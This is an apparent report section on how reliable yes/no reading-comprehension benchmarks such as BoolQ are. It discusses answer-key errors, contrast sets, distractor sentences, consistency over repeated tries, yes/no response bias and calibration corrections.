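Relabelling thousands of items by hand is expensive, so researchers have language models answer the items first and then check those where the models disagree with the key. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 160 items from each of four datasets that ask whether one text is factually consistent with another, which is close to what a BoolQ item asks. Four models answered every item under four wordings of the instructions, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. Where the averaged answer differed from the key, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either answer.

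| Dataset | Text to check | Models disagreed with the key | Key was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In most of the disagreements, the key was right and the models were wrong. But when the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed keys were wrong. The disputed items were hard for the experts too, who agreed with each other on 75.7% of them at first and on 93.2% after discussion.

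Correcting the answer keys raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and moved it from third place to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on items with the original labels, fell from second to eighth, probably because it had learned some of the errors in those labels.

These gains may be somewhat too large. Nahum and colleagues relabelled only the items on which the models disagreed with the key, so every correction moved the key towards the models' answer. They left errors in place where the models agreed with the key. GPT-4 was one of the four models used to flag items for relabelling.

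Knowing which models disagree with an answer key is more useful for finding errors than knowing only that some do. Stronger models match a correct key more often than weaker ones, but they match a wrong key less often because they find the real answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to analyse the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items, mostly from tests of mathematics, science and judging the better of several responses. For each item, they fitted two curves for how often models match the key, one rising towards 100% as models get stronger and one falling towards zero, and flagged the item if the falling curve fitted better. Other language models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys, so that figure partly reflects agreement between models.

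Wrong answer keys can also be used to spot a model that has learned the test. One model in the study, built to rate other models' answers, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the tests or that its makers tuned it too closely to them.

A simple majority of models is much less reliable than the answer key when the two disagree. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity tests when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. A model then checked about 1,000 of the flagged questions against authoritative sources and found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Letting the majority overrule the key would have introduced far more errors than it removed.

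In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples of 250 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, and inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They removed between 41 and 86 questions from each sample and corrected only four to six answer keys. Most of the problems were questions with too many acceptable answers to list. Some of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" There are probably more flaws than they found, because their method misses any question on which all the models match a wrong key.

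Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 15 tests, and on most of the cleaned versions, none of the models of early 2025 answered every question correctly. An answer key with known errors can therefore hide models' real mistakes as well as mark correct answers wrong.

The largest re-examination of BoolQ is by Rosenthal and colleagues, whose annotators judged 13% of the questions unanswerable. For ReCoRD and MultiRC, the checks described above cover only samples and single examples. The effect of a full correction on the ranking of systems on these tests is therefore unknown, but such effects can be large. When Jin, Choi and colleagues corrected 100 items in a test of writing database queries, some of the 16 systems they compared moved by as many as nine places (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, 2026).

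## Do models still answer correctly when the question is slightly changed?

A test normally asks each question in only one form. A system that correctly answers "Did Ines sell any pears?" may have reasoned from the weight of the box, or it may have used a clue that would mislead it if one word changed. Researchers can check which by making a small edit to the passage or question and asking again.

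Some edits, such as adding a sentence about another subject, should not change the correct answer, so a model fails if its answer changes. Other edits should change the correct answer, and a model fails if it repeats its old one.

### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. The sentence resembled the question but was about something else. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," BiDAF, a well-known reading model of the time, changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

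Jia and Liang produced these sentences in four steps:

1. A program changed what the question was about. It swapped nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. The program chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
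3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers threw out any sentence that was still ungrammatical or that contradicted the real answer.

Each item had up to five candidate sentences, and the main test used whichever one lowered the model's score most. Across 16 published models, the average F1 on 1,000 items fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In a milder version, Jia and Liang picked one of the sentences at random, and the average fell to 46.6.

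People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on the main test and to 89.2 on the milder one. The milder test gives the fairer comparison, because the main test counts the worst of five attempts, which lowers anyone's score even if the added sentences have no effect. On the milder test, the models lost about 29 points and people lost 3.4. On the main test, 96.6% of the wrong answers from four of the models came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people, so most human errors were ordinary mistakes.

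Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. The models treated a sentence about a different quarterback and game as if it answered the question, because it used similar words. They more often answered correctly despite the added sentence when the original paragraph repeated part of the question exactly. The question shared a run of four words with the paragraph in 41.5% of the items BiDAF still got right, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. This is good evidence that the models depended on surface matching, which worked as long as the sentence with the answer was also the best match.

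Training BiDAF on such sentences raised its F1 on the main test from 34.8 to 70.4, but helped little once the sentences changed. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the set of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like "Jeff Dean". A program made all the sentences by the same recipe, so the model could learn the recipe instead of learning to read more carefully.

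### Edits that change the answer

Gardner and colleagues wanted edits that follow no single procedure and that change the correct answer. Their reason was that researchers usually collect one large set of items and split it at random into training and test items, so both parts have the same gaps. In the entailment dataset SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in items labeled "entailment". A model can learn to rule out entailment when it sees "cat", and this will raise its score on the test items.

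An edit can expose this rule by keeping "cat" but changing something else so that entailment becomes the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues explain this using a decision boundary, the line that separates inputs with one correct answer from inputs with another. Researchers can't map the whole boundary, but they can check a small part of it around one test item. The inputs that differ only slightly from that item, together with their correct answers, make up its local decision boundary. A contrast set is a sample of those inputs plus the original item.

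Deciding how slight an edit should be takes judgment. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's makers write the edits, because they know best what the dataset is supposed to test and would find it hard to explain to crowd workers. Programs can produce paraphrases, but a program would usually have to be able to do the task already to reliably make edits that change the correct answer. The writers also work without a model's help.

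One person wrote 339 edited questions for 70 BoolQ items and another checked them, which took about 16 hours in all. One original question is "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" The passage mentions only that Sanders took part in the 1992 series, and the labeled answer is "no". Replacing "win" with "play in" changes the answer to "yes". A model that answers from the topic, or from the words "Sanders" and "world series", will give the same answer both times.

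Gardner and colleagues say that a contrast set should test the dataset's original purpose more thoroughly, without introducing new difficulties. Some edits fit this principle poorly. To answer "Does the president live in the White House?", the reader only has to recognize a paraphrase, since the passage calls the building the president's official residence. The edited question is "Did George Washington live in the White House?" The passage says that every president since John Adams has lived there, so the reader also has to know that Washington came before Adams. Some BoolQ questions need an outside fact, but this edit is harder than the question it came from.

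### Accuracy and consistency

Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every version of the question correctly, including the original.

Here is an invented passage in the style of BoolQ:

> The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 to carry trains across the river. The railway closed in 1968, and since 1974 the bridge has been a public footpath. The council does not allow cycling on it.

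The table shows a question about the bridge, three edits, and the answers of two imaginary models. Model A answers "yes" whenever the passage mentions the activity in the question. Model B's answers take into account that the trains stopped, but not the word "ever".

| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you walk across the Harrow Bridge? (original) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
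| Can you cycle across the Harrow Bridge? | No | Yes | No |
| Do trains cross the Harrow Bridge? | No | Yes | No |
| Did trains ever cross the Harrow Bridge? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy on the four questions | | 50% | 75% |
| Every version correct? | | No | No |

An ordinary test would contain only the original question, and both models would get it right. The two models differ in their accuracy across the four versions, but this contrast set adds nothing to either model's consistency because neither answers all four correctly. Random guessing would get all four right one time in 16.

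Consistency also depends on how the mistakes are spread across the sets. Suppose a test has four sets of four questions and a model misses four questions, for an accuracy of 75%. Its consistency is 0% if it makes one mistake in each set, but 75% if all four mistakes are in the same set.

### What contrast sets revealed about BoolQ and DROP

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one of the best models of the time on each. Four of the datasets test reading comprehension with a score that this report has already used. In Quoref, the reader must work out who a word like "he" refers to, and in ROPES, the reader applies a cause described in one text to a new situation.

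| Dataset | Measure | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Accuracy | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | F1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Exact match | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |

For DROP, consistency counts an answer as correct if its F1 is above 0.8.

On BoolQ, the model answered every version correctly in 59% of the sets, a poor result for a model with 86.1% accuracy. But if its mistakes had been unrelated and every set had contained the average of nearly five edits, that figure would have been only about 17%. Its mistakes were therefore probably concentrated in certain sets, which suggests that it understood some passages well enough to answer several different questions about them and barely understood others. Large differences in set size could explain part of the gap.

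Of the ten datasets, DROP had the largest fall in score, at 25.7 points. Gardner and colleagues had noticed patterns that made some DROP questions easy. The most common answer to "how many" questions was 2, and questions about the order of two events usually mentioned them in the same order as the passage did. They made three kinds of edit and scored the model on a sample of 100. Its F1 was 67.5 when the edit added a step of reasoning, 53.2 when it reversed the meaning of part of the question, for example from "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. The last score was the lowest, as one would expect if the model had relied on the usual order, but only about 25 of the 100 edits were of that kind.

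Gardner and colleagues checked whether the edited questions were simply harder. Members of the team who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 6.8 points on Quoref, 3.0 on ROPES, and about one point or less on the other two, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the models' losses on those datasets. The team didn't run the check on BoolQ or DROP.

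Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that the model's boundary is wrong, but a perfect score doesn't show that it is right, because nobody can write every possible edit. A model that answers all four questions about the Harrow Bridge correctly might still fail on "Can you push a bicycle across the Harrow Bridge?" Consistency is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well a model understands the passages.

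*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) added edits to the dates and order of events in DROP, because the original contrast sets had too few of them. It also uses CondaQA, a dataset about negation in which some edits change only what a negative word applies to. One CondaQA question is whether a man called Parsons could use his guitar after a fire, and a model has to answer correctly for both versions of the passage.

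*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) takes its edits from Wikipedia's revision history, as Wu and colleagues did in their study of familiar wording. It applies them to the passages of nine datasets, including BoolQ, DROP, HotpotQA and SQuAD. Nobody made these edits to mislead a model, so they are closer to the changes that occur in real use, but they are less useful for finding out which clue a model depends on.

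### Training on edited questions

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, asked whether edited questions are also good training material. They started with 4,000 BoolQ questions and had crowd workers flip the answer to each one by adding or removing at most four words. This produced a dataset of 17,000 questions. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped any that the workers disagreed on or that the passage didn't answer.

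Unlike Gardner and colleagues, they used a model, RoBERTa, to guide the writers. Writers were to keep trying until RoBERTa had low confidence in the correct answer, although RoBERTa didn't have to get the question wrong. The dataset therefore leans towards questions that were difficult for RoBERTa.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal found that the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ dropped by 15% on slightly edited questions, which were no harder for people than the originals. Gardner and colleagues also measured a 15-point drop on BoolQ. The two results may not be independent, because the first study also used the second's 339 expert edits as a test set.

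The value of edits for training depends on their price. Suppose a budget covers 1,500 new questions, and an edit costs a third as much as a new question. One new question and three edits then cost as much as two new questions, so the budget covers 750 such groups, or 3,000 questions in all. If an edit costs 60% as much as a new question, the same budget covers about 2,140 questions in groups of the same size.

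When an edit costs 60% as much as a new question, models trained on the groups did 9% better on the expert edits than models trained only on separate questions. They also did 4.5% better on yes/no questions from MultiRC, and about as well on BoolQ's own test. The researchers paid 20 cents for an edit and estimate that a new question typically costs 60 cents. At those prices, the gains were about 10% on the expert edits and 5% on MultiRC.

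The advantage of training on edits came from getting more questions for the same money. When an edit cost as much as a new question, a model trained on groups of edits did about as well as one trained on the same number of separate questions. This is still a better result than Jia and Liang's, whose retrained model failed when the added sentences changed slightly. The expert edits differed from the crowd workers' edits, and the MultiRC questions came from another dataset, so the model had learned more than how to handle one kind of edit. However, the MultiRC test had only 260 questions.

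### True and false claims about whole novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to book-length texts. Its test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels averaging 98,500 words. People who had read a novel wrote a true claim about it and then a false one that differed as little as possible. All but four of the novels came out in 2023 or 2024, so models were unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

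One pair of claims on NoCha's website is about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character called Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a key opens, despite her skills. The false claim is that she can, because of her skills. The key is actually the cure for a poisoning and opens nothing. A model can't tell which claim is true by finding a sentence about Nusis and the key, because both claims would match it equally well.

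The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it scores only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing gets 25% of the pairs right. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs, so a bias towards one answer can lower a score below chance. All the open models that Karpinska and colleagues tested scored below 25%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%.

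People agreed with the answer key on 97.4% of 152 single claims, whereas the models were scored on pairs of claims. If the 152 claims formed 76 pairs and the four disagreements fell in different pairs, people would have scored about 95% on pairs, still far ahead of GPT-4o.

Readers also judged how much of the book was needed to answer 121 of the pairs. Of these, 12.4% needed only one or two sentences, 39.7% needed a longer passage, and 47.9% needed the whole book. Models averaged 59.8% on pairs that needed a sentence or two and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book. Their explanations were often wrong even when their answers were right, so pair accuracy can still overstate how well a model has followed a story.

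By February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview had raised the best score to 67.4%, according to *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025). Much stronger models have come out since. Pham and colleagues also trained small models on 19,000 claims written by language models. One with eight billion parameters rose from 27.9% to 76.0% on pairs of claims like those it was trained on, and from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. As with Jia and Liang's added sentences, training helped far more on a test that resembled the training items.

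Pair scores are meaningful only if the system judges each claim separately. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 84.5 on individual claims and got 69.9% of the pairs right. Pair accuracy rose to 93.5% when the system also used the fact that the claims came in pairs. An earlier result of 99.4% was a mistake, because the program had read a hidden field that showed which claims belonged together.

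### Asking the same question many times

A model can also answer the same question differently from one try to the next, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated tries with edited questions. Its 544 short questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, order or layout. The variants need the same skill, but their answers may differ. Only 228 of the questions are purely text, and the rest include an image. The tasks range from counting objects to following rules and spotting false premises, so the test covers more than reading comprehension.

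Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times, without tools. Their main score estimates the chance that a model gets 16 answers in a row right, four to each of the four questions in a family. The measure is strict enough that a model with 23 of a family's 24 answers right scores only 33% on that family, because four answers drawn at random from the six to the missed question have a one-in-three chance of excluding the mistake.

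| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | Four tries at all four questions, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try, and on average they answered 85.8% of whole families correctly. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, that average would be about 60%. The actual average is higher because a model that misses a question once tends to miss it again.

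Missing one question is only a weak sign that a model will miss the other variants, though. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of the questions correctly four times in a row. If its mistakes on the four questions in a family were unrelated, it would pass 77.4% of the families, and it passed 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had a mistake on only one question. The models could evidently do the task, but something in a particular variant threw them off. Often many models failed on the same variant, as in one family about spatial reasoning where 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested did so.

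Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from errors in seeing what was in an image, not from errors in reading. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on families with them. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. This is much like the overstability that Jia and Liang found in 2017, but it is now rare. Kelly and colleagues had also selected troublesome questions, keeping only those that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had failed.

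The scores don't show that models are less reliable than people. Four people answered each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three got right. Even on these, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the five best models when each model had one try. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries. If people's mistakes on four similar questions were unrelated, they would get all four right about 68% of the time.

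## Do models lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the passage says?

A model may get some yes/no questions wrong because it favours one answer, largely regardless of the passage or the wording. Accuracy can hide this when one answer is more common, as in BoolQ, where the answer to about 62% of the questions is "yes".

### How accuracy hides a lean

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the answer to 620 of them is "yes", the same proportion as in BoolQ. One model is right on 95% of the "yes" items and 69% of the "no" items, which makes 589 + 262 = 851 correct answers, an accuracy of 85%. A second model is right on 85% of both kinds, so its accuracy is also 85%. But the first model wrongly answers "yes" to 31% of the "no" items, and the second to 15%.

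Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" items and the accuracy on "no" items. It separates the two models:

| Model | "Yes" items right | "No" items right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "yes" | 95% | 69% | 85% | 82% |
| No lean | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Leans towards "no" | 69% | 95% | 79% | 82% |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 0% | 62% | 50% |

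The third model has the same error rates as the first, but with "yes" and "no" swapped. Its accuracy is six points lower because the answer key has fewer "no" answers than "yes" answers.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for choosing models that grade other models' work. Accuracy and F1 both change with the proportions of "yes" and "no" in the answer key, and F1 also depends on which answer is treated as positive.

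### Sensitivity and response bias

The first model has a lower balanced accuracy than the second, but it isn't necessarily worse at telling "yes" items from "no" items. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates this ability from a lean towards one answer. It assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. "Yes" items usually give more evidence than "no" items, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces mistakes.

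Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and it measures response bias. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

`d′ = z(H) − z(F)`

`c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))`

H is the share of "yes" items that the model answers "yes", and F is the share of "no" items that it wrongly answers "yes". The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64.

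For the model that leans towards "yes", H is 0.95 and F is 0.31. This gives a d′ of 2.14 and a c of −0.57, where a negative c means a lean towards "yes". The model with no lean has a d′ of 2.07 and a c of 0. The two models tell the items apart about equally well, and the first would get about 86% of each kind right if its threshold moved to the midpoint. The formulas assume that the evidence has the same bell-shaped spread in both groups, so the small difference in d′ means little.

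When a test has more "yes" items than "no" items, a slight lean towards "yes" raises accuracy. With 62% "yes" items and a d′ of 2.14, accuracy is highest at a c of about −0.23, and the first model leans further towards "yes" than that.

A model would need to know what share of the correct answers are "yes" to set its threshold this way, and even then it might not use that information well. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and told them how common each kind was. Before assistant training, the models shifted their answers less than this information warranted, and after it, most shifted them too much.

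Dong and colleagues found two real models that resemble the first and third models in the table. On When2Call, which tests whether a model knows when to use a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 mini had similar balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

### What a single "yes" mixes together

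Even the criterion combines several influences on the answer. When a model replies "yes" to a question that ends "Answer yes or no," the reply may reflect its judgement, a preference for the word "yes", or a preference for the option printed first.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences by asking about each course of action in two opposite ways and reversing the order of the printed options. The study used 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. It tested ten leading models with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. The table shows how three imaginary models would reply if each followed only one influence.

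| Question | Options printed | Approves of the action | Prefers the word "no" | Prefers the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | Yes, no | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do you approve? | No, yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do you oppose? | Yes, no | No | No | Yes |
| Do you oppose? | No, yes | No | No | No |

Each bias produces a different pattern, so comparing the four versions shows how strong each one is. Huang measured the biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest total bias, −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last.

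In all four versions, answering "yes" also affirms what the question proposes, so the test can't separate a pull towards the word from a pull towards affirming. Huang therefore repeated the test with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for the affirmative answer. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had seemed almost unbiased in the yes/no version, with a total pull of −0.08. With neutral labels, its pull towards affirming was +0.42, the largest of any model. A pull towards the word "no" had probably hidden this in the yes/no version.

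Reasoning before the answer reduced some of these pulls but not others. For Sonnet 4.5, it moved the total 0.70 closer to zero. For Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the pull of the printed order from −0.13 to −0.02, but the pull of the answer word remained.

Dong and colleagues did something similar with everyday questions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They also asked reversed questions, such as whether using it would be a mistake. Most models had seemed reluctant to recommend a tool. In four of the 16 models, this reluctance was almost entirely a preference for the word "No". The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers accounted for that preference.

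### Saying "no" when the answer is unknown

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) asked whether a model's lean towards "no" depends on what it knows. They used seven datasets. Three had yes/no questions (BoolQ, StrategyQA and PubMedQA), and four had short-answer questions that they converted into yes/no questions (HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and TriviaQA).

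Song and colleagues first asked four models the questions without any passage and let them say they didn't know. For the yes/no datasets, a model chose among a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They kept a question only if the model made the same choice with the options in three different orders. They then sorted each model's questions into those it knew, those it got wrong, and those it said it didn't know.

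Next, they asked each question in two formats. One required "yes" or "no", and the other offered two full statements that meant the same as "yes" and "no". Their basic measure is accuracy on "no" items minus accuracy on "yes" items, so a positive number means a lean towards "no". The table gives this difference in percentage points for BoolQ questions asked without the passage.

| Model | Known, yes/no | Unknown, yes/no | Unknown, two statements |
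|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 79.5 | −12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.2 | 81.7 | 40.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −6.5 | −2.6 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 16.0 | −20.0 |

The yes/no format made Llama and GPT-4o say "no". When they chose between a positive and a negative statement instead, they slightly favoured the positive one. If they had said "no" out of reasonable doubt about claims they were unsure of, they would have favoured the negative statement too.

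Song and colleagues measure the effect of the format with a negative bias score, which is half the difference between the two formats. For Llama on the unknown BoolQ questions, it is (79.5 + 12.5) ÷ 2 = 46 points. Across the four models and seven datasets, the score for unknown questions was positive in 24 of 28 cases. Each BoolQ figure for unknown questions comes from only about 100 of them, and Mistral's results show that the pattern isn't universal.

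Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually made the bias worse. GPT-4o correctly answered that the author of the novel *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. When prompted to reason step by step, it gave the right author but added that there was no widely available information about his attending, and changed its answer to "no".

### Models lean in different directions

Many models lean towards "no", but not all do. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026), Hasan, Greff and Grissom gave 29 models one or two sentences and a question about what follows from them. For example, "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that Savir might be there, but not that Savir will certainly be there. Fifteen of the models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no".

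| Model | Accuracy | Right when "yes" is correct | Right when "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 74% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 57% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 59% | 23% | 90% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | 94% | 10% |

(The last two columns give valid and invalid inferences equal weight, but the accuracy column doesn't, so Sonnet's accuracy can be higher than both.)

The first two models have similar accuracy even though they lean in opposite directions. The lean also depends on how the question is phrased. On plain questions, Opus 4.7 accepted 89% of valid inferences and rejected 87% of invalid ones, so it had almost no lean. Its preference for "no" appeared on negated questions such as "Is it false that…?"

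*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. Five models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In English, all five chose the second of two options more often when the choice was reworded as a yes/no question, where choosing it meant answering "no". The increase ranged from 31% to 203%. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. In German, for example, the rewording made Llama 3.1 8B choose the second option more than twice as often and GPT-4o choose it less often.

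Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the evidence that this holds for both meanings is weak. When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a "no" meant choosing the first option. The five models said "no" only 269 to 1,605 times, although they had chosen the first option 1,768 to 2,985 times in the original wording. Each model moved away from the first option, whether "yes" or "no" expressed that choice. The original wording also always listed that option first, so a preference for the first position may have inflated the original counts.

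*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a preference for "no". The study tested eight models in six languages on up to 105 short moral stories, using "wrong" in one version of the question and "right" in the other. On plain questions, all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no". On average, models gave the same verdict 22 points less often when it required "yes" than when it required "no".

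### Do these leans carry over to reading tests?

Some of these studies are closer to reading comprehension than others. The moral dilemmas come with a text, but the question asks for an opinion and has no answer key. Song and colleagues' main results are about memory, since the models saw no passage. Hasan and colleagues' items are short reading tests, although a program generated them from templates. Braun's tasks are closest to BoolQ in form, because the model reads a clause and answers a question about it, and two of the nine tasks are textual entailment.

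Huang also had each model rate every course of action, without a yes/no answer, to measure how strongly it favoured one. The leans almost disappeared where the model strongly favoured one action and were largest where it had almost no preference. If reading works the same way, a model will answer correctly despite its lean when the passage is clear, and the lean will decide its answers on difficult or ambiguous items.

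Song and colleagues tested this more directly by adding the passages, which made their questions a reading test. On questions the models had said they couldn't answer, the average lean towards "no" over the seven datasets shrank from 63.8 to 16.6 points for Llama, from 83.0 to 41.1 for Qwen and from 27.1 to 15.0 for GPT-4o. Mistral's lean was small both without the passages (5.5) and with them (6.7). Averaged over the four models, the negative bias score fell from about 21 points to 7, so the lean carries over to reading at about a third of its strength. The strongest model they tested dates from 2024, and Opus 4.7's even results on plain questions suggest that the best current models would lean less on BoolQ, whose questions are rarely negated.

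### Calibrating the answer words

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed the best-known correction in *Calibrate Before Use*. They found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the examples in its prompt, appeared near the end of those examples, or were common words in general. To measure the lean, they replaced the test input with a content-free one, such as "N/A". A model without a lean should then give both answers equal probability. In one test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for a content-free input.

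The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input. If a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", dividing by the empty-input probabilities of 61.8% and 38.2% gives scores of 0.97 and 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on the models of that time.

Estimating a model's lean by replacing the input with "N/A" works less well for reading tests, because each item has two parts that the model must compare. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that writing "N/A" for both the question and the sentence made a model lean towards "entailment", probably because the two parts matched. The paper instead estimates the lean from the model's average scores over a batch of real items. This is less reliable on a test like BoolQ, where part of the average tilt towards "yes" is correct because most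 of the answers are "yes".

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tried a related correction on BoolQ. They divided each answer's probability by the probability it had when the model saw only the closing words of the prompt. Given only those words, two sizes of GPT-3 always answered "yes", which scores 62.2%, and two others always answered "no", which scores 37.8%. Given the whole item, the four scored between 58.5% and 62.5%. The correction lowered the smallest model's score by five points, raised the largest's by 1.5 and hardly changed the other two. These models could barely do the task, so they had little ability for the correction to reveal.

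Calibration helps most when a model can tell the items apart but has a badly placed threshold. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models on balanced yes/no questions, including 1,200 from bAbI's simple stories, and generally found a moderate lean towards "no". Llama 3.1 8B, before its training as an assistant, gave the same answer to about 91% of the bAbI questions and scored 59%. Because the questions were balanced, 59% is the highest accuracy possible with that split, so the model must have been right nearly every time it gave the rarer answer.

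| Correction | Accuracy on bAbI |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| Empty input | 70.8% |
| Average over a batch | 85.5% |
| Average over a small balanced set (RBCorr) | 87.9% |

The assistant version of the same model started at 86.6% and gained only two or three points from any method. A correction computed for a different prompt or model kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10% of cases, and a correction from a different dataset did so in 22%. A tester therefore has to compute a new correction for each combination of model, prompt and dataset. This requires the probabilities of the answer words, which a written reply doesn't show.

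### Asking the opposite question

Another remedy is to ask each question in two opposite forms and combine the answers. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.7 to "Is it true that Ines sold some pears?" and 0.5 to "Is it false that Ines sold some pears?" The second answer implies a probability of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 that she sold some. The average of 0.7 and 0.5, which is 0.6, estimates the model's judgement of the statement, and half their difference, 0.1, estimates its lean towards "yes".

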